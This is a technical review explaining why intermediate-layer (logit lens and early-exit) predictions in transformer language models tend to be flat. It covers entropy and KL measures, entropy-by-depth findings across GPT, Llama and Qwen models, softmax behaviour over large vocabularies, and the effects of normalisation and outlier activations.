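# Why early-exit predictions in transformer language models are often flat and uninformative

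## What is an early-exit prediction, and when is it called flat?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It passes a vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and normally decodes the vector into probabilities only after the last layer. An early-exit prediction is the probability distribution produced by applying the same decoding step to the vector after an intermediate layer.

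Researchers use early-exit predictions to watch an answer form, and engineers use them to save the computation of the remaining layers. These predictions are often flat, meaning that they spread probability over so many tokens that they give almost no hint of the final answer. Training fits the decoding step to the last layer only, so a flat prediction may mean that the model has not yet worked out the answer, or only that the decoding step is poorly suited to the earlier layer.

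### The output step, and how to apply it early

Take one token position in a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the path. The model looks the token up in an embedding matrix and gets a vector of d numbers, h_0. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. It does so in two steps: an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP) transforms what has collected at the position itself. Since layers only ever add, a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. If u_k stands for everything that layer k adds, the state after layer ℓ is

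h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

After the last layer, L, three operations turn the vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales it. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Next, the unembedding matrix W_U compares the normalised vector with one learned direction per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score, its logit. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, so that they come out positive and sum to one. In one line:

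p_L = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a width d of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the last step computes 50,257 weighted sums of the same 1,600 numbers.

Every h_ℓ has the same d entries as h_L, and nothing prevents anyone from putting it into the same formula:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This is the logit lens. It involves no training and no new parameters. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what the substitution amounts to. The last state is the intermediate one plus everything the later layers add:

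h_L = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L

If each of those later contributions is zero, h_L equals h_ℓ and the model's output formula becomes the logit lens. The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it in much the same way.

The lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing. In the real model they do contribute, and W_U learned its directions from states that included their contributions. Zero is also not a neutral replacement for those contributions. If the later layers add roughly the same vector whatever the input, the output step will have come to rely on that constant, and the lens removes it along with the rest.

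The residual stream is an exact sum of component outputs, and Ferrando and colleagues use this to write the final logits as a sum of direct contributions, one from each component. But the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this divisor as fixed for a given input, so the logits remain a simple sum. The logit lens recomputes the divisor from h_ℓ. An early logit therefore lacks the later components' contributions and also has a different divisor from the final logit.

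Published versions of the lens also differ on this step. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, applies the final normalisation to every state it decodes, while the formula in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplies the raw state by the unembedding matrix. The formula may omit the normalisation only as shorthand. If the method omits it too, this matters a good deal for flatness, because the logits then scale with the length of h_ℓ, and small logits make the softmax flat.

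### What the lens showed on GPT-2

The logit lens got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020). A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had used the same method in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. They fed every hidden layer of BERT, a model trained to restore masked words, into its own output layer. This recovered the input sentence, with more than 80% of tokens correct at the intermediate layers of most of the models they tried. However, BERT's output layer predicts the token at its own position, while GPT-2's predicts the next token, so GPT-2's early layers have to start turning the input into that prediction.

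In nostalgebraist's main example, GPT-2 processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens at early layers were mostly wrong, but often sensible. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at earlier layers and a comma at the final layer (the paper has "billion"). After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The top tokens usually started as nonsense, then became words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some positions skipped the nonsense. By the middle layers, the model's eventual top token generally ranked high, even where it was not yet first. The distance from the final distribution shrank smoothly with depth after one abrupt jump at the first layer, and the decoded states almost never looked like the input token.

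These early results suggested that the model forms a decent guess well before the final layer and then refines it, but the same post includes an exception. A text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the phrase again. GPT-2 correctly completed it with "plasma", but the lens ranked that word low until the very last layers, even though it had already appeared in the prompt.

Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable tokens before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer in the readout. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which GPT-2's layers had seemed to discard immediately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now describes early predictions as generally diffuse and narrowing with depth, with some exceptions.

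Results on GPT-2 may also make the method look better than it is. A small 2026 experiment by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, measured where the lens ranks the model's final top token across 60 prompts on GPT-2 small. The median rank stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer, which looks excellent for a vocabulary of 50,257. But subtracting a fixed offset in the readout that favours common tokens worsened the median at the first layer from 43 to 910. This is one test on one small model, but the problem is general, because commas and short function words are often the final top token, and a readout that favours them regardless of the input will score well on rank.

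### Two things people mean by early exit

Belrose and colleagues use "early exiting" to mean reading the distributions at a model's intermediate layers as evidence of how it arrives at its output. All the layers still run, and the output doesn't change. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for stopping the computation at an intermediate layer once the prediction looks confident enough, which reduces delay and cost. The distribution at that layer then becomes the output. Systems built for this often add exit heads, which are decoders trained to get usable output from an intermediate layer.

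A flat prediction gives researchers studying the model something to explain. It also gives engineers trying to skip layers a reason to keep computing, since sampling from a nearly even distribution produces nearly random text. A sharp prediction can mislead both groups. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10. If that happens, a researcher who relied on the layer 10 prediction would mistake it for the model's final answer, and an engineer who stopped there would output the wrong token.

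### Three measures

The standard measure of flatness is Shannon entropy. For a distribution p over the vocabulary,

H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, when all have equal shares. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For GPT-2 the ceiling is ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats or 15.6 bits.

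Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, but not which token it favors. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, including "Paris" and "London", and the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model's final logits are 3 for "Paris" and 0 for each of the other three tokens. At intermediate layer A, the logits are 0.3 for "Paris" and 0 for the rest. At intermediate layer B, they are 3 for "London" and 0 for the rest.

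| | Paris | London | Rome | Madrid | Entropy (nats) | KL to the output (nats) | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.870 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.53 | 0 | – |
| Layer A | 0.310 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 1.38 | 0.68 | yes |
| Layer B | 0.043 | 0.870 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.53 | 2.48 | no |

The maximum entropy for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so layer A's distribution is about as flat as possible. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of plausible tokens, which is 3.96 for layer A and 1.70 for the final output. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) tested this interpretation on four real models by comparing changes in entropy with changes in the number of top tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so entropy loosely tracks the number of plausible tokens.

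Entropy does not depend on which tokens receive which probabilities. Swapping the probabilities of "Paris" and "London" leaves it unchanged, so layer B has exactly the same entropy as the final output even though it gives high probability to the wrong token.

KL divergence to the output catches the error. It compares the two distributions token by token:

KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ) = Σ p_L(v) ln [p_L(v) / p_ℓ(v)]

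It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the early layer gives little probability to a token that has high probability in the output. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number. Layer B, which is confident in the wrong city, scores 2.48 nats, nearly three times the 0.86 nats that a perfectly even distribution would score. Layer A scores 0.68 nats, only slightly better than the even distribution, although its top prediction is correct.

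Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the most likely token at a layer is also the most likely token in the final output. Layer A agrees at this position and layer B does not; a layer that agreed at three positions out of four would score 75%. The measure does not account for the size of the lead, so a lead of eight percentage points counts as much as near certainty. With a large vocabulary, the lead can be much smaller, and a layer can have high top-1 agreement while nearly all its probability is on other tokens.

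No fixed threshold separates flat predictions from sharp ones, and high entropy is not necessarily a fault. The next token is nearly certain after "Harriet Tub", an example from *LLM Microscope* (2025). But many tokens could follow "She opened the", so even a good final prediction will be fairly spread out. The entropy of an early prediction is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the entropy of the final output at the same position.

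### What could make a prediction flat

Layer A is an example of how this could happen. Its logits are the final layer's logits divided by ten, so the tokens are in the right order, and multiplying the logits by ten would recover the final output.

Another possibility is that the output step decodes the state incorrectly. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that computes the same thing as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. The rotations preserve all the information, but the logit lens produces meaningless output. nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 was unlikely to do this, since layers that only add to a vector tend to leave it in the same coordinates. However, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, points out that training does not fit intermediate states to the final unembedding matrix. If incorrect decoding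 is the problem, a readout trained for the specific layer should find the answer where the logit lens does not.

An early-exit prediction may also be flat because the model hasn't computed the answer yet. If a late layer retrieves the decisive fact from earlier in the text, rescaling can't produce that fact at an earlier layer. Or a middle layer may represent something other than a next token, such as the topic of the sentence or an intermediate step towards the answer, which next-token scores convey badly or not at all.

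These causes can operate together, and we can rarely distinguish them from a single lens reading. In the "plasma" case, GPT-2 may have retrieved the word from earlier in the text only in its last layers, or it may have already represented the word at that position in earlier layers, in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode. We would expect the low rank in either case.

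## How flat are intermediate predictions, and does it differ between models?

Nearly every model's intermediate predictions become sharper towards the last layers, but model families differ in where this final fall in entropy begins. Some models also look fairly sharp in the first layers and go flat in the middle before sharpening again. Papers on early-exit predictions often say that entropy is high in the early layers and falls sharply in the later ones. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* describes it this way, citing 2024 work by Wendler and colleagues. Other measurements support the late fall better than the high early entropy.

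### Entropy by depth in GPT, Llama and Qwen

Ali and colleagues compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a blank prompt, let it generate 32 tokens, and averaged the entropy of each layer's predictions over those tokens to get the model's entropy profile. In GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long, high plateau, and falls only near the final layers.

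Models of different sizes in the same family have similar entropy profiles when depth is measured as a fraction of total layers, so layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. In a larger model, entropy seems to follow the same curve but change less at each layer. Entropy may not start low in every Llama, though. An appendix to the same paper describes image models whose entropy starts high and falls mostly in the final layers, and likens them to GPT models and the larger Llamas.

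Ali and colleagues conclude that profiles group by model family and not by size, but the results from their classifier make this less clear. The classifier, which looks up the most similar known profiles, identified a model's family with an F1 score of 98 out of 100 and its size class with a score of 96. They split the data into random halves, so profiles from the same model probably landed in both. With only 12 models, the classifier could do well on both tasks just by recognising individual models.

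In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy to choose an internal layer to train with reinforcement learning. For each of 12 models, they averaged entropy over every token the model generated while answering problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. In every model, entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero at the top. The Llama models, which have 28 or 32 layers, converged only in the last three. In the Qwen models, entropy fell gradually. In DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, unlike in the other two families, it fell mostly in the middle layers.

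Further training hardly changed these curves. Qwen3-4B's curves were much the same before and after post-training, and Llama models given extra pretraining had curves much like the original's. Tan and colleagues infer that architecture and initial pretraining determine the pattern. That seems right, but the model families differ in architecture, training data and vocabulary, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these matters.

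Tan and colleagues also decoded the input and output of each MLP as if each were a final state. In Qwen3-4B, the MLP outputs were flatter than the inputs in layers 1 to 6, about equally flat in layers 7 to 26, and sharper in layers 27 to 36. In the Llama models, the outputs were slightly flatter than the inputs at almost every layer, and sharper only at the last layer. However, they normalised the MLP's input before decoding it but not the output, so the comparison mixes the effect of the MLP with the effect of normalising.

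### How the readout changes the curve

Ali and colleagues find that predictions from Llama's first layers are sharp, while Tan and colleagues find them flat. The most likely reason for the difference is the final normalisation. Ali and colleagues' published code applies it, although the formula in their paper leaves it out. Tan and colleagues leave it out on purpose, and report "less stable entropy dynamics and weaker interpretability" when they include it.

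If Llama's early states are short vectors, their predictions would look flat without the normalisation but could still look sharp with it. However, nobody has published a comparison of the two readouts on the same Llama model and text, and a blank prompt is very different from a mathematics problem.

Read literally, Tan and colleagues' formula also skips normalisation at the last layer, where the model itself applies it. If they computed it that way, the near-zero entropy they report for that layer is not the entropy of the model's real output, which could be higher.

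In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) ran six open models on nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, applying the final normalisation. Entropy rises with depth, then falls around the middle of the stack. For Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the fall closely follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

| | Models | Text | Final normalisation | Tokens counted in the entropy | Entropy by depth |
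|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 12, from 100M to 9B parameters | Generated from a blank prompt | Yes, in the code | Whole vocabulary | GPT: high, then a gradual fall. Llama: low, long high plateau, late fall |
| Tan and colleagues | 12, from 3B to 14B | Generated answers to mathematics problems | No | Whole vocabulary | High, then near zero. Llama falls in the last three layers, Qwen gradually, DeepSeek-Math mid-stack |
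| Hu | 6, from 7B to 21B | Generated from nine prompts | Yes | Top 256 | Rises, then falls mid-stack |

Hu's entropy values aren't comparable with the others because Hu kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each layer and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. This caps the entropy at ln 256, or 5.5 nats, while the full vocabularies of these models allow about 12. It can also make a flat prediction look sharp. Suppose one of Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens has 9% of the probability, the next 255 share 1%, and the rest share the remaining 90% evenly. The full entropy is 11.0 nats, close to the maximum of 11.8. Over the top 256 alone it is 0.9 nats, because the leading token now has 90% of the probability. A low value in Hu's data therefore means that one or a few tokens are much more likely than the rest of the top 256, but they may still hold little of the total probability.

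Some findings hold despite these differences in method. Llama's predictions sharpen late with or without the normalisation. Qwen's start to sharpen well before the last few layers in both Hu's data and Tan and colleagues'. The evidence on the earliest layers is much weaker, because the only study that finds flat predictions there in every model is also the only one that does not normalise.

### Rising entropy as a widening set of candidates

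If each layer simply brought the prediction closer to the answer, we would not expect a plateau after a sharp start. Ali and colleagues explain this pattern as the model expanding its set of candidates when entropy rises from one layer to the next, and pruning the set when entropy falls. The candidates at a layer are the most probable tokens that together cover 60% of the probability. On this account, a Llama model starts with a few candidates, has many more through the middle layers, and discards most of them at the end.

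The correlation between entropy and the number of candidates is not enough to establish the account, because a larger set at the next layer is an expansion only if it keeps candidates from the previous one. Ali and colleagues therefore checked how many candidates neighbouring layers share, and found a consistently high overlap. This supports the account over short distances, but less so over long ones, because even if each layer keeps 80% of the original candidates that remain, only about 1% of the original set is left after 20 layers.

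They also tested whether accuracy depends on the expanding layers. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they found the layers that raised entropy most (expanding layers) and the layers that lowered it most (pruning layers). They then reran the model while skipping some of these layers, so that the skipped layers added nothing to the residual stream. As a baseline, they skipped randomly chosen layers. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma 2 models, skipping expanding layers also did more harm than skipping pruning layers. In the fourth, the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter version, skipping pruning layers did more harm.

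So a layer that makes the prediction flatter can be essential to the answer, but the reason may be its position rather than that it widens the set of candidates. In Llama models, entropy starts low and then climbs, so the largest rise may well be in the early layers, and models often fail without their first layers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a different type of model, whose accuracy on ten arithmetic problems fell from 70% to zero without layers 1 to 4, and to 30% without layers 15 to 18. Skipping random layers does not control for position, so a better control would skip layers at the same depth that leave entropy unchanged.

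A simpler possible explanation for the plateau is that the middle layers write information that the output step decodes badly. Entropy would then rise without the model representing any additional candidates for the next token. Entropy profiles can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A settled top token and a sharp distribution

Predictions often don't sharpen at the layer where the top token settles. Hu recorded each token's settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top token of the logit lens stays the same as the final one. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers. The share is 85% for gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settles 87% of the way up, and only 33% for Meta-Llama-3.1-8B.

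According to the Llama figure, the top prediction for two thirds of tokens is settled before the last eight of the 32 layers. Tan and colleagues measured Llama models, including the instruction-tuned version of this one, and found that they converge only in the last three layers. If both results hold for the same text, the final top prediction already ranks first for several layers while the distribution is still flat.

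But they may not hold for the same text. Hu always took the most likely token, which tends to get the Llama base model stuck in loops. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it used only 45 different ones. The next token in a loop is easy to copy from earlier in the text, so the prediction could settle at an earlier layer than it would in ordinary writing.

In Hu's data, entropy falls around the middle of the stack, but most tokens settle later. So for several layers, one or a few tokens clearly lead the rest, but the leader is often not the model's final prediction. Because of the cut at 256 tokens, we can't tell how much probability these temporary leaders have.

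Protein language models show a similar separation, but they process chains of amino acids instead of text, and many of them fill in hidden positions using the context on both sides instead of predicting what comes next. Their vocabulary has about 20 tokens, so entropy cannot exceed about 3.0 nats, and a random guess agrees with the final output about 5% of the time. A flat prediction is therefore spread over far fewer options than in a text model.

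Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, studied 26 such models from seven families on 40 protein sequences. They used a tuned lens, which adds a trained step for each layer before the usual normalisation and decoding. Top-1 agreement with the final output is often already fairly high in the early layers, and then changes little through much of the stack. KL divergence to the final output stays level or falls slightly over the same layers, and drops clearly only in the later ones.

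Siji and colleagues take this to mean that the later layers mostly adjust confidence in a top prediction that is already settled. That is reasonable, but they do not report entropy, and KL divergence would also fall if the later layers only redistributed probability among the other 19 amino acids. The pattern also doesn't hold in the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used model family, where top-1 agreement increases most in the final layers.

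Siji and colleagues also tested intermediate predictions against laboratory data instead of the model's own output. They used ProteinGym, which contains 217 datasets on how mutations affect proteins. A model can rank the mutations by the probability it assigns to them, and they computed these rankings from every layer, using the model's original output step. ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters ranked mutations well by the middle layers and improved little after that. In ESM3, which also handles protein structure, the rankings barely improved over the first 60% of the layers. A useful ranking can thus appear long before the final distribution does, but only in some models.

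Zhong and colleagues found no such gap in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, which generates text by starting with a sequence of masked positions and filling them in over many passes, in no fixed left-to-right order. They tested it on ten grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 tokens generated over 64 passes. At each of the 32 layers, they applied the final normalisation and the output step, then compared the top token with the model's final text.

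Early layers rarely predicted the right token. In the late layers, accuracy and the probability of the right token rose and entropy fell, all at about the same depth and most clearly in the final layers. When a late layer changed the top token, it more often corrected a mistake than introduced one. So this model seems to become accurate and confident at about the same depth, at least on these ten problems. The comparison slightly understates the layers' accuracy, because a prediction can match the output of the current pass and still count as wrong if a later pass chose a different token.

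### How general flatness is

Nearly all the text models in these studies, which range from 100 million to 21 billion parameters, sharpen their predictions late. The main exception is DeepSeek-Math, which sharpens mostly in its middle layers. Flat predictions before that point are common, but they depend on the model family and the layer. "Flat" describes the early layers of GPT models and the middle layers of Llama models fairly well. It fits Qwen models less well, because they have no long plateau with a sudden drop at the end.

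Low entropy in Llama's early layers is easily mistaken for an early answer. An early prediction can be about the wrong thing. When Belrose and colleagues decoded BLOOM's layers, for example, they often got the input token back. A system that stopped computing as soon as entropy fell below a threshold could stop at layer 2 of a small Llama model, before the plateau. To avoid this, it would need either a minimum depth in addition to the threshold or a readout trained for the early layers.

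Flatness also depends on the task. Ali and colleagues gave models short children's stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words or name its main idea. A classifier could tell these three tasks apart from the entropy profiles alone, with scores between 95 and 98, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In a variant of this test on one Gemma model, the score was 77 using only the last layer's entropy and 90 using all the layers, so the intermediate layers' entropies carry information about the task that the last layer's does not. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, report that their patterns stay stable across mathematics and difficult science questions. These findings can both be true if the model family determines the broad shape of the curve and the task changes its details. In that case, an average profile is a poor guide to how flat the prediction will be at a particular layer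 for a particular token.

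## Why is a softmax over a large vocabulary flat unless one token stands far out?

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so the leading token's share depends on the combined weight of tens of thousands of others. A layer can rank the right token first by a seemingly large logit margin and still produce a nearly flat distribution.

### How large a lead the top token needs

Take GPT-2's vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens, for which ln V = 10.82. Suppose one token's logit is higher than the rest by a lead g, and all the other logits are equal. The top token's probability is then

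p_top = e^g / (e^g + V − 1)

A lead of 8 makes the top token about 2,981 times as likely as any other token. But there are 50,256 other tokens, so the top token gets only 2,981 / 53,237 of the probability, or 5.6%.

| Lead of the top token | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 10.81 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 10.43 |
| 10.82 | 50% | 6.1 |
| 13.02 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 15.42 | 99% | 0.2 |

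Most of the change happens between leads of 8 and 13. Multiplying every logit by about 1.63 turns the second row into the fourth without changing the ranking of the tokens. In the earlier four-token example, the logits of layer A had to shrink tenfold to become flat, but a much smaller change in scale is enough with a real vocabulary.

For a given range of logits, the top token's probability is highest when all the other tokens share the lowest logit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the highest and lowest of n logits differ by δ, every probability lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. They study attention, where softmax divides weight among the input tokens, but the algebra is the same for a vocabulary. If GPT-2's logits at some layer span a range of 8, no token can have a probability above 5.9%.

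The required lead grows with ln V, so it increases slowly as the vocabulary gets larger. With the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1, a lead of 8 gives the top token a probability of 2.3%, and it needs a lead of 13.96 to reach 90%.

### Entropy when the logits follow a normal distribution

Real logits vary. A simple model treats them as V independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Z is the sum of e^(z_v) over all tokens, where z_v is the logit of token v, the entropy of the softmax is

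H = ln Z − Σ p(v) z_v

The average of e^z for a normally distributed z is e^(μ + σ²/2), so ln Z is approximately ln V + μ + σ²/2. The second term is the average logit, weighted by probability. Weighting a normal distribution by e^z moves its centre up by σ² and leaves its width unchanged, so this average is approximately μ + σ². Subtracting gives

H ≈ ln V − σ²/2

*Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing which tokens to sample, derives a formula with the same shift. The formula implies that half of the probability belongs to tokens whose logits are more than σ² above the mean.

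| σ | Entropy from the formula (nats) | e^H, the rough number of plausible tokens | Typical probability of the top token | Expected number of tokens more than σ² above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.32 | 30,500 | 0.08% | 7,970 |
| 2 | 8.82 | 6,800 | 1.2% | 1,140 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 560 | 6.5% | 68 |

The last column shows why the formula fails for large σ. The formula assumes that half of the probability lies above μ + σ², but at σ = 4 we would expect fewer than two of the 50,257 tokens to be there. At σ = √(2 ln V), or about 4.65, we would expect fewer than one in ten vocabularies to have even one. The probability then goes to tokens with lower logits, which are more numerous, so the true entropy is higher than the formula gives. Averaged over random draws, the true entropy is about 6.5 nats at σ = 3 and about 4.4 nats at σ = 4, where the formula gives only 2.8. The formula reaches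 zero at about 4.65 and gives impossible negative entropies beyond that.

Under the same model, a token that holds half of the probability must match the total weight of all the others, so its logit must be ln V + σ²/2 above the mean. For σ = 2 this distance is 12.8, or 6.4 standard deviations. No value of σ brings it below 4.65 standard deviations, while the largest of 50,257 normal draws is typically only about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. So a confident prediction needs an outlier that the normal distribution would rarely produce.

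Final-layer logits have such outliers. Tang and colleagues plotted the logits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a question from AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and found that most formed a bell curve, with a few far to its right. The top logit was about ten standard deviations above the mean. This distance stayed above ten standard deviations during generation, and more tokens shared the probability when it was smaller.

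They give 1.9 as a typical standard deviation of the logits. At that value, with Llama 3's vocabulary, the bulk alone would have an entropy of about 10 nats, and its top token would get about half a percent of the probability. A token ten standard deviations out would get more than 99%. The model's final prediction is therefore sharp because of a handful of tokens, and without them the distribution would be nearly flat. An intermediate layer that had not yet separated any token from the bulk would give a flat prediction even if its σ matched the last layer's.

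However, Tang and colleagues looked only at final logits. The normal model is plausible for an intermediate state that isn't strongly related to any token, because each logit is then a sum of thousands of small products. It is less plausible if the state favours a group of tokens together. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the direction that Llama 2's unembedding matrix responds to most strongly is closely related to how common each token is. A large component along this direction would raise or lower the logits of all the common tokens together.

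### What the final normalisation removes

With RMSNorm, and leaving aside its learned gains, every normalised state has length √d. The logit of a token is the dot product of this state with the token's row in the unembedding matrix, w_v, so

logit(v) = √d · |w_v| · cos θ_v

where |w_v| is the length of the row and θ_v is the angle between the row and the state. The gains multiply each entry by a fixed number, so we can fold them into W_U. LayerNorm's learned offset adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the input.

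Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Suppose each row of W_U has length 2, so that logits could range from −128 to 128. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64, so a state pointing in a random direction has logits with a standard deviation of about 2. For one token to get half of the probability, its logit must be about 12.4, which requires a cosine of about 0.097, or an angle of about 84 degrees. A state can therefore predict a token confidently while almost perpendicular to that token's row, though a random state would almost never come that close to any row.

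Veličković and colleagues make the related point that, in attention, only large weights can make the softmax sharp when normalisation fixes the lengths of the vectors. The logit lens uses the same weights at every layer, so any difference in flatness between two layers must come from the direction of the state.

Changing the length of h_ℓ without changing its direction does not affect the readout, because the normalisation divides the length out. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only for extremely short vectors.) Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that a network can have a residual stream of a different scale at every layer and still compute the same function if its blocks compensate. To check this, Mazaheri doubled the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards, with the necessary compensation, and no logit in the model's output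 changed by more than 0.000014. A readout with a trained offset, such as the tuned lens, does depend on the length of h_ℓ, because the offset stays the same when the state grows.

Without the final normalisation, short hidden states give flat predictions because the logits shrink with the state's length. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median magnitude of a hidden state's entries is about 0.2 at a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The full distribution in the paper suggests a root mean square of perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 at an ordinary position, so normalising would make the state two or three times longer. If the logits had a standard deviation of 2 with normalisation, skipping it would reduce that to 1 or less and raise the entropy from about 8.4 nats to at least 9.9.

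An unnormalised readout would also show entropy falling at the end of the network even if the states never changed direction, because the states get longer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the states of ordinary tokens start to lengthen 40–60% of the way through the layers and grow sharply towards the end. Gemma 7B is an exception. Its states start long, shrink, and lengthen again in the late layers, so an unnormalised readout would tend to give flatter predictions at its middle layers than at its first ones.

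### Length that produces no logits

Normalisation fixes the length of the state, but some of that length can lie in directions that W_U maps to zero. If these directions hold a share s of the squared length, all the logits shrink by a factor of √(1 − s), which flattens the prediction without changing the ranking. To reduce a lead of 13.02 to 8, s would have to be 62%. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, adjust the model's confidence by changing this share.

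Cancedda measured how much of the state in Llama 2 lies in directions that barely affect the output of W_U. A singular value decomposition of W_U ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly W_U responds to them, and Cancedda calls the weakest 5% "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over tokens, the dark part of the state was always less than 0.75 times as long as the rest. The ratio for a random vector would be about 0.23, so these states may hold far more dark content than a random vector would.

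Even at a ratio of 0.75, though, the dark part holds only 36% of the squared length, and the logits lose at most 20% of their size. That loss can matter near the transition. In GPT-2's vocabulary, reducing a token's lead from 10 to 8 lowers its probability from 30% to 5.6%. But a 20% loss would still leave a 90% prediction at about 40%, so it cannot explain why an early prediction is nearly uniform when the final one is confident. The ratio is an average over tokens, so some states may lose more. Directions just outside the weakest 5% may also contribute little to the logits.

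A few very large entries could have a stronger effect. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe residual sinks, which are fixed dimensions of the residual stream that are much larger than the others at most token positions. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square, so a very large entry shrinks all the others. In one of their models, the learned gain for the sink dimension was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1, so the normalisation almost erased the large entry too. They prove that the maximum length of the normalised state falls as the outlier's share of the original length rises.

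Experiments suggest that models rely on this shrinking. When Qiu and colleagues capped residual stream entries at 100 in a 2-billion-parameter model, training diverged. When they instead added a small trained gate after each normalisation, which can rescale the state directly, the outliers became smaller and the loss improved slightly.

Residual sinks are a more plausible cause of flat ordinary predictions than most proposed causes, since they occur at most positions. But a sink with the same share of the state at every layer would shrink the final logits as much as the early ones, and training would have adjusted W_U to compensate. A sink can make an intermediate prediction flatter than the final one only if its share is larger at the intermediate layer, or if different dimensions are large there. Qiu and colleagues do not decode intermediate layers, and they show the sinks averaged over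 depth, so their results do not establish whether either condition holds. Applying the logit lens to their gated models would be a good test. If the middle layers are just as flat as those of ungated models, residual sinks are probably not the main cause.

### Massive activations and the Mix-Compress-Refine account

Much larger outliers occur at a few positions. Sun and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, in a hidden state whose median entry is 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

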